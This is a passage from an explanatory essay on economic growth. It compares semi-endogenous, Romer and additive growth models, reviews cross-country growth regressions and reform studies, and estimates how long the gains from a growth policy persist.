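where R is the number of researchers and θ is their productivity. Suppose research accounts for all of a 2% growth rate. A subsidy that increases the number of researchers by 5% then raises growth to 2.1% for as long as it lasts, which is exactly the boost in our running example.

For an economy with increasing returns, Cowen replaces the lobster with a colony of fertile rabbits. Losing a few rabbits early on means losing all their descendants, and a one-time loss of resources can likewise do lasting damage to growth. Cowen concludes that people who believe in increasing returns should worry more about welfare spending that shrinks the economy than people who believe in the Solow model should.

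### Semi-endogenous growth

Romer's equation assumes that a given number of researchers can always raise knowledge by the same percentage, however much people already know. Semi-endogenous models drop that assumption:

yearly addition to knowledge = θ × R × A^φ.

Here A is the stock of knowledge, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. If φ is 1, this is Romer's model. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge is θR/A^(1−φ), which falls as knowledge accumulates unless R keeps rising. Growth can stay constant only if it equals n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the long run n can't exceed population growth, because a country can't go on increasing the share of its people who do research.

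Charles Jones, who developed this theory, gives a simple version in his lecture slides (Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*). Long-run income per person is proportional to R^γ, where R is the number of researchers, so it grows at γn, where n is the population growth rate. Jones assumes that γ is 1/3, so population growth of about 1% gives long-run income growth of 0.3% a year. Raising the number of researchers by 5% would eventually raise income per person by 1.6%, whereas in Romer's model it would raise the growth rate permanently.

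The transition can be very slow. Solving the equation for an economy already on its long-run path shows that the boost to growth from extra researchers fades by about n each year. Half the gain takes 69 years to arrive if n is 1%, and 23 years if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, roughly the recent worldwide rate.

With logarithmic utility, a boost to growth that fades by 2% a year adds the same expected well-being as one that has a 2% chance of ending each year, if past gains remain. In semi-endogenous growth models, the boost fades even when everyone is sure the policy works, leaving output higher but not permanently raising its growth rate. An appraisal that already includes this fading should apply a loss rate only for other risks, or it will count the fading twice.

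Policy can still change long-run growth in this model by changing how fast research effort grows. If γ is 1/3, an extra 0.1 percentage points of population growth adds about 0.03 points to income growth. Jones shows that if population shrinks instead, knowledge approaches a ceiling and growth stops. A lasting increase in a, the share of research tasks done by machines, could also raise long-run growth, because the long-run growth rate of knowledge is n/(1 − φ − a). If a reaches 1 − φ, growth accelerates without limit. In 2023 Jones listed as an open question why 150 years of automation had not already sped up growth.

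### Steady growth despite more research and schooling

If more research or investment raises growth permanently, growth should have risen as countries did more of both. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) begins by imagining an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

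Yet many of the supposed causes of growth had increased greatly. Between 1950 and 1986, the average schooling of American adults aged 25 and over rose from 9.3 to 12.6 years. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Investment in equipment rose from just over 4% of output to more than 7% in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. If these changes permanently raise the growth rate, something else must have offset them almost exactly, which Jones considers an astonishing coincidence.

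The averages are imprecise. US growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Romer's model still fails, because it predicts that five times as many researchers would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, but a permanent boost of 0.1 points could easily go unnoticed. Jones (2002) later called the constant trend only an approximation in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. Growth was 1.75% in 1870–1929 and 1.95% in 1950–1994, a difference of 0.2 points, which is twice the boost in our example.

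For investment, the Y = AK model predicts a smaller change. With A at 1/3, raising the investment share by three percentage points adds one point to growth, which is too small a change to rule out with these averages. So Jones also used data from fifteen rich countries to trace what happens after a country's investment share rises by one point and stays there. Growth speeds up at once, but the extra growth is gone after about six years, leaving output per person about 1.1% higher. Because fast growth can also cause investment, he repeated the estimate under a range of assumptions about that reverse effect, and the boost never lasted more than about eight years. These results clearly contradict a permanent boost to growth. They fit the Solow model fairly well, since it implies a long-run gain in output per person of 1.3% to 2%, depending on α.

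Semi-endogenous theory holds that growth stayed near 2% while research expanded mostly because of temporary sources of growth. In Jones's 2023 accounts for the United States since the 1950s, rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points and a larger share of people in work contributed 0.2. The remaining 1.3 points came from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. Jones attributes 0.7 of those points to a rising share of people in research, 0.3 to better use of talent and resources, and 0.3 to population growth. Only population growth can continue forever, so on this account the United States has been in transition for seventy years, and growth will eventually slow unless something new replaces the other sources.

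The split depends on the assumption that γ is 1/3. With a larger γ, more of past growth would come from research and population, and the eventual slowdown would be milder.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Supporters of permanent growth effects had a good reply to the 1995 test. Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young pointed out that a larger economy also has more products. If the number of products rises along with the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Total research can then increase fivefold without raising the growth rate. But a subsidy that puts more researchers on every product would still raise the growth rate permanently.

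National figures can't settle this, because they combine old products with new ones. In a 2020 paper, Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb therefore studied research productivity within single products. If the reply is right, a constant number of researchers should keep improving a given product by the same percentage each year.

The clearest case is computer chips, whose transistor counts have doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of roughly 35% a year. Jones reports that each doubling now takes 18 times as much research as it did then, so research effort has had to double about every ten years. The study found the same pattern, though not always as strong, in corn and soybean yields, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and publicly traded firms. These results are strong evidence against a constant θ within products and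 support semi-endogenous growth.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) agree that growth has become harder to achieve but dispute the reason. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. If ideas were getting harder to find, firms should be getting fewer patents for the same research, but the average number of patents per unit of research input has risen. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster productivity growth, and that relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

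Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may now patent smaller advances than they used to. But if Fort and colleagues are right, research subsidies may work about as well as before, and governments should look elsewhere for the cause of the slowdown. Even then, Romer's prediction fails, because total growth still has not risen with research.

### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

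All three theories describe growth in percentages. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP instead rises by a constant amount each year. That amount is a smaller percentage of TFP each year, so the growth rate falls steadily even if nothing has gone wrong.

Philippon later tested this more formally with Callum Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) and David López-Salido in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). In the paper, US productivity is set at 1 in 1947 and rises by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. When the models are fitted to 1947–1983 and used to forecast 1984–2019, the constant-percentage model predicts far too much growth, while the constant-amount model comes close to what happened.

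They also compared ten-year forecasts from both models using data since 1890. They began by giving the constant-percentage model a 90% probability, but by 2022 the evidence had shifted nearly all of that to the constant-amount model. The data could not distinguish the models before about 1960, partly because growth was slow and partly because it sped up in the 1930s. In a similar comparison of 23 countries since 1950, the constant-amount model had smaller forecast errors in 22. (The exception is Ireland according to the text, but Greece according to the table of errors.) Taiwan and South Korea also fit the constant-amount model when they were growing very fast, while the evidence from China is ambiguous.

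Part of this success could come from differences in how the models represent noise. Random shocks have a constant size in one model and grow with productivity in the other, so a model could score well because it describes the shocks better, even if its trend is wrong. Callum Jones and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts while ignoring the noise. The model with growth in constant amounts still had less than half the average squared error for the United States.

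The model in *Additive Growth* fits the longer record less well, because the yearly amount of growth has to change in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the United States it more than tripled at the last break, so a forecaster in 1925 who expected constant amounts would have badly underestimated growth over the next fifty years. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, can look much like a single curve with constant percentage growth. The model describes the period since 1930 well but can't be used to predict whether another break is coming. In the more cautious National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Jones and colleagues call US growth "conditionally additive".

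Suppose a policy permanently raises the yearly amount by 10%, from 0.025 to 0.0275. If US productivity is now about 3 on this scale, it would be 3% higher than without the policy after fifty years and 6% higher after two hundred, and the gain could never exceed 10%. A permanent increase in the yearly amount therefore slowly raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

Growth by a constant amount each year corresponds to φ = 0 in the semi-endogenous equation, provided that research effort is constant. But research effort has risen several-fold since 1950, so with φ = 0 the yearly amount should have risen by the same factor, and it didn't. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that their model doesn't solve this puzzle. Their result and the fall in research productivity both count against the idea that a policy can permanently raise the percentage growth rate, but the two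 findings don't fit together into one theory.

### Evidence from temperature shocks

The effects of growth policies are hard to measure because governments rarely adopt them at random. Temperature, however, varies more or less at random from year to year, and nearly every country has decades of temperature records. Economists studying climate damage have therefore gathered much of the best evidence on whether a shock to an economy has a lasting effect.

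Suppose that a year 1°C warmer than usual lowers output by 1%. The cost of permanent warming of 1°C depends on what happens next:

- If output fully recovers the following year, it stays 1% below its old path for as long as the warming lasts.
- If output never recovers, each warm year takes off another 1%, and after 75 years output is 53% lower.
- If 15% of the remaining gap closes each year, the loss levels off at about 6.5%.

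Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, applied the results of eight studies to the same forecasts of warming and growth. One of them, by Marshall Burke and colleagues (2015), projected damage as if output never recovers, although its evidence for this was ambiguous. On that assumption, climate change lowers US output in 2100 by 16.5%. The other seven studies give losses of 0.4% to 3.4%. One tonne of carbon dioxide does about $1,000 of damage to the United States if the effects are permanent, and $10 to $65 if they are not.

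In one of the seven, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton estimated 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and output, and checked how well each predicted data left out of the estimate. Versions in which temperature affects growth gave a very wide range of losses by 2100, while those in which it affects only the level of output gave a much narrower range. Newell, Prest and Sexton found no statistically significant effect on growth. Using their level-effect version, Kopits and colleagues put the US loss at 0.5%.

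Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow found something in between. They isolated the part of each year's temperature that earlier temperatures could not predict, then followed output for nine years after each of these shocks. They also corrected for the tendency of warm years to follow warm years. In a country with an average temperature of 15°C, 9% of a temperature shock remains nine years later, so some of what looks like slow recovery is continued heat. Even after this correction, the damage to output lasted for years. Their estimates imply a US loss of 3.4%, about seven times the loss from the Newell study's version.

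You can't tell from the size of a loss how long the effects last. Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz also get a loss of 3.4%, even though they find mostly temporary effects on growth, because they find much more damage in the first year.

These results support Cowen's lobster over the rabbits, at least for temporary shocks to output. But Nath, Ramey and Klenow observed only nine years of recovery, so their view that damage eventually fades rests partly on their argument that countries share technology, which keeps their growth rates from drifting apart forever. The same argument applies to reforms. A country that improves its tax system may get ahead of its neighbours, but to keep pulling away it would have to speed up technological progress without the others benefiting. Research policy could still have a permanent effect if it sped up progress for the whole world, and temperature data can't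 test that.

### One reform over 200 years

To see how much the choice of theory matters, suppose economists agree that a reform works but disagree about which kind of effect it has:

- **A level effect.** Consumption rises by 5% at once and stays 5% higher. (This simplifies the Solow model, where the rise takes some decades.)
- **A transition.** Growth is 0.1 points higher for fifty years, then returns to its old rate. (In a semi-endogenous model the boost would fade gradually.)
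- **A permanent boost.** Growth is 0.1 points higher forever, as in Romer's model.

The last column shows the total gain in logarithmic utility over 200 years, assuming no pure time preference and no risk of losing the gains.

| | Gain in year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Total utility gain over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8 |
| 50-year transition | 1.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.8 |
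| Permanent boost | 1.0% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 22.1% | 20.0 |

Over 200 years, the permanent boost is worth about twice as much as either alternative, a smaller difference than one might expect from the theoretical dispute. Over any period up to 97 years, the level effect is worth more because it arrives sooner. Over a thousand years, the permanent boost is worth 500 units and each of the others about 49.

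For some decisions the theories give nearly the same answer. If the reform requires giving up a fifth of consumption for ten years, it breaks even in year 46 with a level effect, year 70 with a transition and year 67 with a permanent boost. If the sacrifice lasts fifty years, the break-even years are 229, 248 and 150.

A risk of losing the whole gain narrows the differences further. With a 2% loss rate, the total over all future years is 2.4 for the level effect, 1.6 for the transition and 2.5 for the permanent boost. At 0.5%, the totals are 9.8, 8.8 and 40. So whether growth effects are permanent matters a lot if gains last for centuries, and hardly at all if they usually disappear within fifty years.

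## How well do we know which policies raise growth?

The 2% used so far for p, the chance that a policy works, is a number Cowen made up to explain a point. Economists have spent decades looking for evidence to replace such guesses, first by comparing growth across countries and later by following countries through particular reforms.

### How a growth regression works

A cross-country growth regression is a formula that predicts each country's growth from its characteristics:

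growth = a + b × (initial income) + … + β × (policy) + error.

A computer finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The coefficient β is how much faster countries with one more unit of the policy grew than countries that were alike in every other respect on the list. Researchers usually average growth over two or three decades to smooth out booms and recessions.

*I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (Sala-i-Martin, 1997) estimated many such coefficients for growth between 1960 and 1992. On average, a country twice as rich as another in 1960 grew about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly, other things being equal. Investing an extra 1% of output in equipment was associated with 0.22 percentage points of extra growth, about twice the boost in our running example.

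In *Growth Empirics and Reality*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) give three reasons why β usually doesn't measure cause and effect. If it did, p would be easy to estimate.

There are too few countries to test every proposed cause of growth at once. Theories of growth don't exclude one another, so evidence that inequality affects growth doesn't rule out an effect of trade. By 2001 economists had proposed well over 90 causes, but had data on at most about 120 countries. A regression that included every cause would give estimates too imprecise to be useful. Researchers therefore include only a handful, and the estimated effect of one policy can depend on which other causes they include.

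Causation may also run the other way, because growth can make a country more democratic, more open to trade or better governed. One remedy is to find something that affects trade but could not result from growth, and use only the part of trade that it explains. Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer used geographic features, including a country's land area, in this way. Growth doesn't change a country's area, but Brock and Durlauf point out that area may affect growth in ways other than through trade. Large countries may have more ethnic divisions, for example, or spend more on their armies.

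Finally, using a single β means assuming that a policy has the same effect everywhere. Brock and Durlauf doubt that a change in civil liberties affects growth equally in the United States and Russia. The measures are often crude, too. A standard index of political rights ranked South Africa at least as high as South Korea between 1972 and 1984, even though most South Africans couldn't vote.

### Which results survive a change of model?

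In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992), Ross Levine and David Renelt tested how much the results of growth regressions depend on which other variables are included. They kept initial income, investment, secondary schooling and population growth in every regression, then added every combination of up to three other variables from a pool. They called a result robust only if it kept the same sign and stayed statistically significant in every regression, which means roughly that the estimate was always at least twice the typical size of its chance error. The data covered growth over 15 or 29 years. None of more than 30 policy and political variables passed. Investment did, but governments influence it rather than choose it.

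Under this test, called extreme bounds analysis, one unfavorable regression is enough to reject a variable, however badly that regression fits the data. Sala-i-Martin showed how strict this is by running 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables. Only the Confucian share of the population passed, and it mostly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Initial income also failed, although it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

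He replaced the veto with an average that gave more weight to better-fitting regressions. A variable passed if at least 95% of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero, and 21 of the 59 did. Most of these, such as latitude, religion, mining and being in Latin America, are of no use in setting policy. Perhaps a third describe something a government could change, such as openness to trade, the rule of law and distorted exchange rates. Inflation, all measures of government spending and most other measures of openness failed.

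Some of the 21 may be flukes. A variable could pass by showing either a positive or a negative effect, so about six of 59 variables with no effect on growth would pass by chance. Sala-i-Martin also collected variables that other researchers had already found significant, which makes flukes more likely.

Bayesian model averaging treats every combination of variables as a possible model, gives each a starting probability, and raises the probability of those that fit well. A variable's inclusion probability is the total probability of the models that contain it. *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller, 2004) applied a version of this method to 67 variables, which can be combined into about 150 quintillion models. It found that 18 variables were strongly related to growth, 3 marginally and 46 weakly. The strongest evidence was for the price of investment goods,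 primary schooling and initial income.

### What happens when the income data change?

The 2004 study's method selects different variables when the income data are revised. Most growth studies take incomes from the Penn World Table, which converts national figures into comparable prices and is periodically corrected. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, applied the method to two successive versions of the table covering the same years, 1960 to 1996. Ten variables had an inclusion probability above 50% in at least one version, but eight of them were below 50% in the other. By the 2004 study's standard for robustness, 23 variables were robust in at least one version, but 13 of them were robust in only one.

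The price of investment goods was one of the three strongest results in 2004, but its inclusion probability fell from 77% with the data used then to 2% with data released two years later. The inclusion probability for fertility rose from 3% to 91%.

The method produces these swings because it turns small differences in fit into large differences in probability. With 88 countries, a model's weight depends on the sum of its squared errors raised to the power −44. If a revision reduces the squared errors of all models containing a variable by 1.5%, their weight nearly doubles. When each model had only one variable, a variable that explained 33% of the variation in growth received a probability of 84%, while one that explained 25% received 0.6%.

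The revisions can be large. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) found that Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries over about 25 years in one version and the second fastest in the next. Across all countries, the difference in average growth over 29 years between the two versions had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, fifteen times the boost we are trying to detect.

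Yet Johnson and colleagues also re-examined thirteen well-known studies and found that the results of those using long averages mostly held up after the revisions, while the results of those using annual data held up less well. This is compatible with the other result, because a regression with a few well-chosen variables can keep its conclusion even if the revisions change which of 67 variables ranks highest. But we then rely on the researcher to have chosen the variables well, which is the problem that averaging across models was meant to solve.

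Results can also depend on unusual countries. In *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, Sturm and de Haan (2005) used a method that limits the influence of outliers and found that different variables were significant. Economists argued for years over whether the apparent benefits of equipment investment depended on including Botswana, though Brock and Durlauf thought critics had exaggerated Botswana's influence.

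### Two kinds of model uncertainty

Brock and Durlauf distinguish two kinds of doubt about the right model. Theory uncertainty is doubt about which causes belong in the regression, and heterogeneity uncertainty is doubt about which countries are similar enough to share a regression. They propose averaging across models that differ in both respects.

Suppose two models are equally probable. One finds that a policy adds 0.3 points to growth, the other that it subtracts 0.1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A researcher who reports only the first model will announce a clear success. The average effect is 0.1 points, the same as in our running example, but the standard error is now 0.22, because it includes the disagreement between the models as well as the chance error within each:

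variance = 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

The policy now has about a 58% chance of helping and a 42% chance of doing harm.

To allow for differences between countries, Brock and Durlauf add a second copy of each variable, set to zero for countries outside a chosen group. If the copy improves the fit, the group probably follows a different model. They applied this method to a 1997 study in which William Easterly and Ross Levine argued that ethnic divisions explained much of Africa's slow growth from the 1960s to the 1980s. In the original regression, a country where everyone belonged to a different ethnic group would grow 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a single group. Averaging over different sets of causes raised this to 2.2 points, so the finding held after allowing for theory uncertainty.

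Allowing the effect to differ in Africa produced an estimate 7 to 10 times as large there, while the effect outside Africa was only marginally significant. The African estimate is too large to take literally, since it implies that moving halfway along the diversity scale lowers annual growth by about seven percentage points. Still, it is good evidence against using one formula for every country. Sala-i-Martin had found almost nothing when he tested the same variable with one formula for all countries, though he also considered a much wider range of other causes.

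Minier (2007), in *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions*, found the same kind of problem in Levine and Renelt's pessimistic 1992 results. She repeated their test on the poorest three quarters of their countries, and five variables that had failed in the full sample now passed. Higher government spending and taxes were associated with slower growth, and budget surpluses with faster growth. Splitting the sample makes it more likely that a variable will pass by chance, but the fragility that Levine and Renelt reported seems to come partly from fitting one formula to both rich and poor countries.

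Taking differences between countries seriously leaves fewer comparable countries, and so less evidence. It also doesn't solve reverse causation, as Brock and Durlauf acknowledge. They recommend using the whole range of estimates in a decision, instead of ignoring every policy whose estimated effect isn't statistically significant.

### Studies of actual reforms

A different approach is to start from an event, such as a reform or a sudden rise in growth, and look at the years around it.

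In *Growth Accelerations*, Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik (2005) looked for cases since the 1950s in which growth in income per person rose by at least two percentage points and stayed higher for at least eight years. They found more than 80, far more than most economists expected. After eight years, such an acceleration leaves a country at least 17% richer than it would have been at the old rate. But standard explanations accounted for few of the accelerations, and most economic reforms did not produce one. Reform did help predict which accelerations would last beyond eight years.

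The average country had about a one-in-four chance of a growth acceleration in any decade. Some reforms will therefore happen to come just before a boom, and a government can easily take credit for the boom.

Easterly had been among the leading doubters of reform. He had shown that growth in the typical developing country fell to about zero in the 1980s and 1990s, just as many governments were adopting the policies that economists recommended. *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019) revisited the question with almost two more decades of data. Extreme inflation, badly overvalued currencies and similar distortions had become much rarer. The countries that reduced them most tended to see growth improve most, and both Africa and Latin America had done well after reform. Easterly did not claim that reform was the cause, and a strong rise in commodity prices in the 2000s also helped many of the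 same countries.

Kevin and Robin Grier claim in *The Washington Consensus Works* (2021) that increases in economic freedom cause growth. They identified 49 cases between 1970 and 2015 in which a country's score on an index of economic freedom jumped and stayed up, then compared those countries with similar ones that had not reformed. After ten years the reformers were about 16% richer than the comparison countries, or 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

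This conflicts less with *Growth Accelerations* than it appears to. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik asked whether reforms lead to booms, while the Griers measured the average gain, which can be substantial even if most reforms produce no boom. But the Griers counted only reforms that lasted. Governments are more likely to keep a reform when the economy is doing well, so leaving out abandoned reforms probably makes reform look better than it is. A government deciding whether to start a reform also faces the risk of having to abandon it.

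Research on democracy has changed even more. In 1996 Robert Barro concluded from a growth regression that ["more democracy is not the key to economic growth"], which Brock and Durlauf cite as typical of the strong advice drawn from such work. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson reached the opposite conclusion in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared each country with itself before and after it became democratic. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, and the recovery afterwards could look like a benefit of democracy, so they adjusted for this too. They found that democratisation raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years, or 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Despite the paper's title, this effect in their statistical model is a gradual rise to a higher level of income rather than a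 permanent increase in the growth rate.

### Do we know more about what harms growth?

The regressions give some support to Cowen's claim that economists know more about what damages growth than about what raises it. In *A Non-Linear Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (2000), Kalaitzidakis, Mamuneas and Stengos repeated Levine and Renelt's test with a more flexible formula and found that distortions such as unstable credit and misaligned exchange rates robustly lowered growth. *Specification and sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2002) also found that unstable inflation and credit were two of the few robust variables.

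Neither unstable inflation nor unstable credit passed Sala-i-Martin's main test. Coups and wars did pass, but only because the test gave most of the weight to a few well-fitting regressions. Coups were significant in just 3% of the regressions that included them, and both variables failed when every regression counted equally. Hardly anyone doubts that civil war harms an economy. If this method can barely detect that harm, its failure to detect a good policy's benefit is weak evidence that the benefit doesn't exist.

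A standard growth regression can't show an asymmetry between harm and help, because it uses the same coefficient for both. If one more unit of exchange-rate distortion lowers growth by some amount, the coefficient implies that removing a unit raises growth by that amount. So Cowen's claim can't be right about every policy, at least where the damage is reversible.

How useful the evidence is depends on where a country starts. A government with an overvalued currency and runaway inflation can correct both, and the studies by Easterly and the Griers suggest that doing so helps. Extreme policies like these also have larger effects, which are easier to detect. A country that already avoids those mistakes can learn from the same studies what not to do, but not how to grow faster, which is what a rich country considering a policy like our running example needs to know.

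### What this implies for p

To estimate how much a good growth regression could tell us about a boost of 0.1 points, we can use the standard errors in Sala-i-Martin's regressions. For yes-or-no characteristics, such as having fought a war or being a former colony, they are mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 points. We take 0.25 as typical and suppose we start with Cowen's 2%.

A study this precise has a 5.5% chance of finding a significant gain if the boost is real, and a 2.3% chance if the policy does nothing. A significant result therefore raises p from 2% to only 4.7%, and an insignificant one lowers it to 1.9%. If the claimed boost were a full percentage point, a significant result from the same study would raise p to 47%, and an insignificant one would lower it to 0.05%.

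These figures assume that the study used the right model and that causation ran only one way, so real studies should change our beliefs less. For policies that would raise growth only slightly, p stays close to its starting value, and we have to rely on theory or more direct evidence to judge them. A proposal to add a full percentage point to growth deserves more suspicion if many countries have tried it without a visible result.

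If "working" means that people are richer ten years later, p is much higher for removing severe distortions. A figure above one half seems reasonable, although an average gain of 16% could come from a few large successes and many reforms that achieved little. But in our running example, a policy works only if its boost is permanent.

### Why a ten-year effect can't show a permanent one

The table compares three very different futures that are consistent with the Griers' 16% gain after ten years. In the first, the extra growth continues forever. In the second, it fades by 1.8% a year, the rate at which economies approach their long-run path, as implied by Sala-i-Martin's estimates. In the third, it stops after year 10 and people keep what they have gained.

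| Gain in income after | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra growth is permanent | 16% | 35% | 110% | 341% |
| Extra growth fades by 1.8% a year | 16% | 31% | 71% | 112% |
| Extra growth stops after year 10 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A ten-year study can't distinguish between a permanent boost to growth, one that fades and one that stops. A twenty-year study could identify a boost that had stopped, but the permanent and fading boosts would still differ by only about 2.5% of income, which is less than the error in the data. If the differences between versions of the Penn World Table are independent across countries, averaging over 49 reforms still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, or more than 4% of income over twenty years.

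Growth regressions cover longer periods, but most of them include initial income, and a negative coefficient on it implies that a policy's effect on growth fades as income rises. Sala-i-Martin's estimates imply that investing an extra 1% of output in equipment raises growth by 0.22 points at first, and that growth then slows as the country gets richer. If the same formula holds in later decades, income ends up about 18% higher than it would have been without the extra investment, and the gap stops widening. The regression therefore describes an effect on the level of income rather than on its long-run growth rate.

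The chance that a policy permanently raises growth is therefore the chance that it raises income at all, multiplied by the chance that the effect is permanent if it does. If these are 60% and 5%, the overall chance is 3%. Even a perfect ten-year study could raise only the first to 100%, so the overall chance could not rise above 5%.

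## How long do the gains from a policy last?

The value of the policy in our running example depends heavily on how long its gains last. If the policy works, it is worth a hundred times as much at a loss rate of 0.5% a year as at 5%.

The gains from a policy can end in three ways. A government may repeal the policy. Growth may return to its old average even though the policy stays in force. Or a war, a revolution or some worse catastrophe may wipe out the difference the policy made. Economists have measured repeal fairly well. They have only indirect evidence about the other two, and little more than guesses about the largest catastrophes.

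### Repeal

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the histories of more than 800 state policies that American voters approved or rejected after 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023). A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5%, so if the approved and rejected policies differ decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

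A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Passing therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force by about 40 percentage points. The gap starts near 100 points, so it shrinks by about 60 over the century. Repeal accounts for only about 20 of those points, and the rest come from voters or legislators later adopting policies that had failed.

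A fall from 100 points to 40 over a century is an average loss of 0.9% a year. Most of the loss comes early. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about fifty years, which implies a rate of 1.4% a year in the first half-century and about 0.4% in the second. We would expect this slowdown if some policies are more fragile than others.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also found that many defeats are temporary. It compared towns where a land conservation referendum barely failed with towns where one barely passed. The towns where it failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums and pass about 0.28 more, which is broadly in line with Freitas-Groff's figure of just under 40% over a century.

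Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Persistence was weaker for policies that had more news coverage or directly affected more people. In a simulation, it was also about a quarter weaker for policies with more than 55% support, because these would probably have passed eventually anyway. People would probably keep paying attention to a major growth reform that cost a fifth of consumption for ten years. Both results suggest a higher loss rate for such a reform than for a typical referendum.

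The sample also comes from states that were under the same national constitution throughout the period. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and of referendums abroad, but none of these samples covers countries where a coup can cancel every reform at once. A law can also stay in force long after it has stopped contributing to growth.

The boost from adopting a growth policy now ends if the policy is repealed, or if the country would have adopted it later anyway, but the gains made by then can remain. Suppose a country rejects the policy in our running example and adopts it twenty years later. From then on it grows as fast as a country that adopted the policy at once, but it stays 2% poorer. If past gains are kept and the loss rate is 0.9%, the expected gain from the policy levels off at about 12%.

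### Growth returning to its average

A country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth rates in successive decades, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The correlation is also low over longer periods. Among 23 countries with records going back to 1870, it was 0.12 between one thirty-year period and the next. Portugal, for example, had decent growth in the late nineteenth century and negative growth between 1900 and 1929, but was among the fastest-growing countries after 1960.

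The things that supposedly cause growth, such as schooling and government policy, change slowly. Their correlations from one decade to the next were mostly 0.6 to 0.9. If good policies produced fast growth and stayed in place, fast growth should have lasted too.

Easterly and his co-authors offer two explanations, which have very different implications for the loss rate. One is that each country may have a lasting growth rate, hidden by luck in the form of large random shocks. Suppose lasting differences between countries account for a third of the variation in growth over a decade and luck for two thirds. Over thirty years the good and bad luck partly cancel out, but even a perfect measure of policy would explain only 60% of the variation. On this view a policy could raise growth for as long as it stays in force, and we could learn nothing from the low correlations about how long the boost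 lasts.

Luck affects growth. In the 1980s, a country grew about 0.85 percentage points faster if its export prices rose relative to its import prices by enough to add 1% of GDP a year. These shocks, along with wars, debt crises and foreign transfers, explained somewhat more of the variation in growth that decade than policies did, though less in the 1970s.

The other explanation is that countries share technology, as Nath, Ramey and Klenow argue. A country's policies then determine how rich it is compared with others, and a reform raises its growth only temporarily. This theory predicts low or negative correlations among places already near their long-run positions. Easterly and colleagues found roughly that among American states, where the correlation was about zero between the 1960s and 1970s and negative between the 1970s and 1980s. Chinese provinces also showed negative correlations.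 The researchers call this evidence consistent with the theory but "far from decisive".

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers 2014), by two of the same economists, uses twenty more years of data. It gives correlations for up to 142 countries between 1950 and 2010. The averages are as follows.

| Decades compared | Average correlation in growth |
|---|---|
| Successive decades | 0.33 |
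| One decade in between | 0.19 |
| Two decades in between | 0.07 |

We can use these figures to separate luck from lasting differences. Luck that affects only one decade lowers all three correlations by the same proportion, so it can't explain why they fall as the decades get further apart. The fall from 0.33 to 0.07 over twenty years implies that the lasting part of growth differences fades by about 8% a year. This estimate is rough because only two comparisons have two decades in between, and one of those correlations was slightly below zero. The estimate also covers every cause of growth differences, including oil discoveries and recoveries from war, whose effects may fade faster than those of a good policy.

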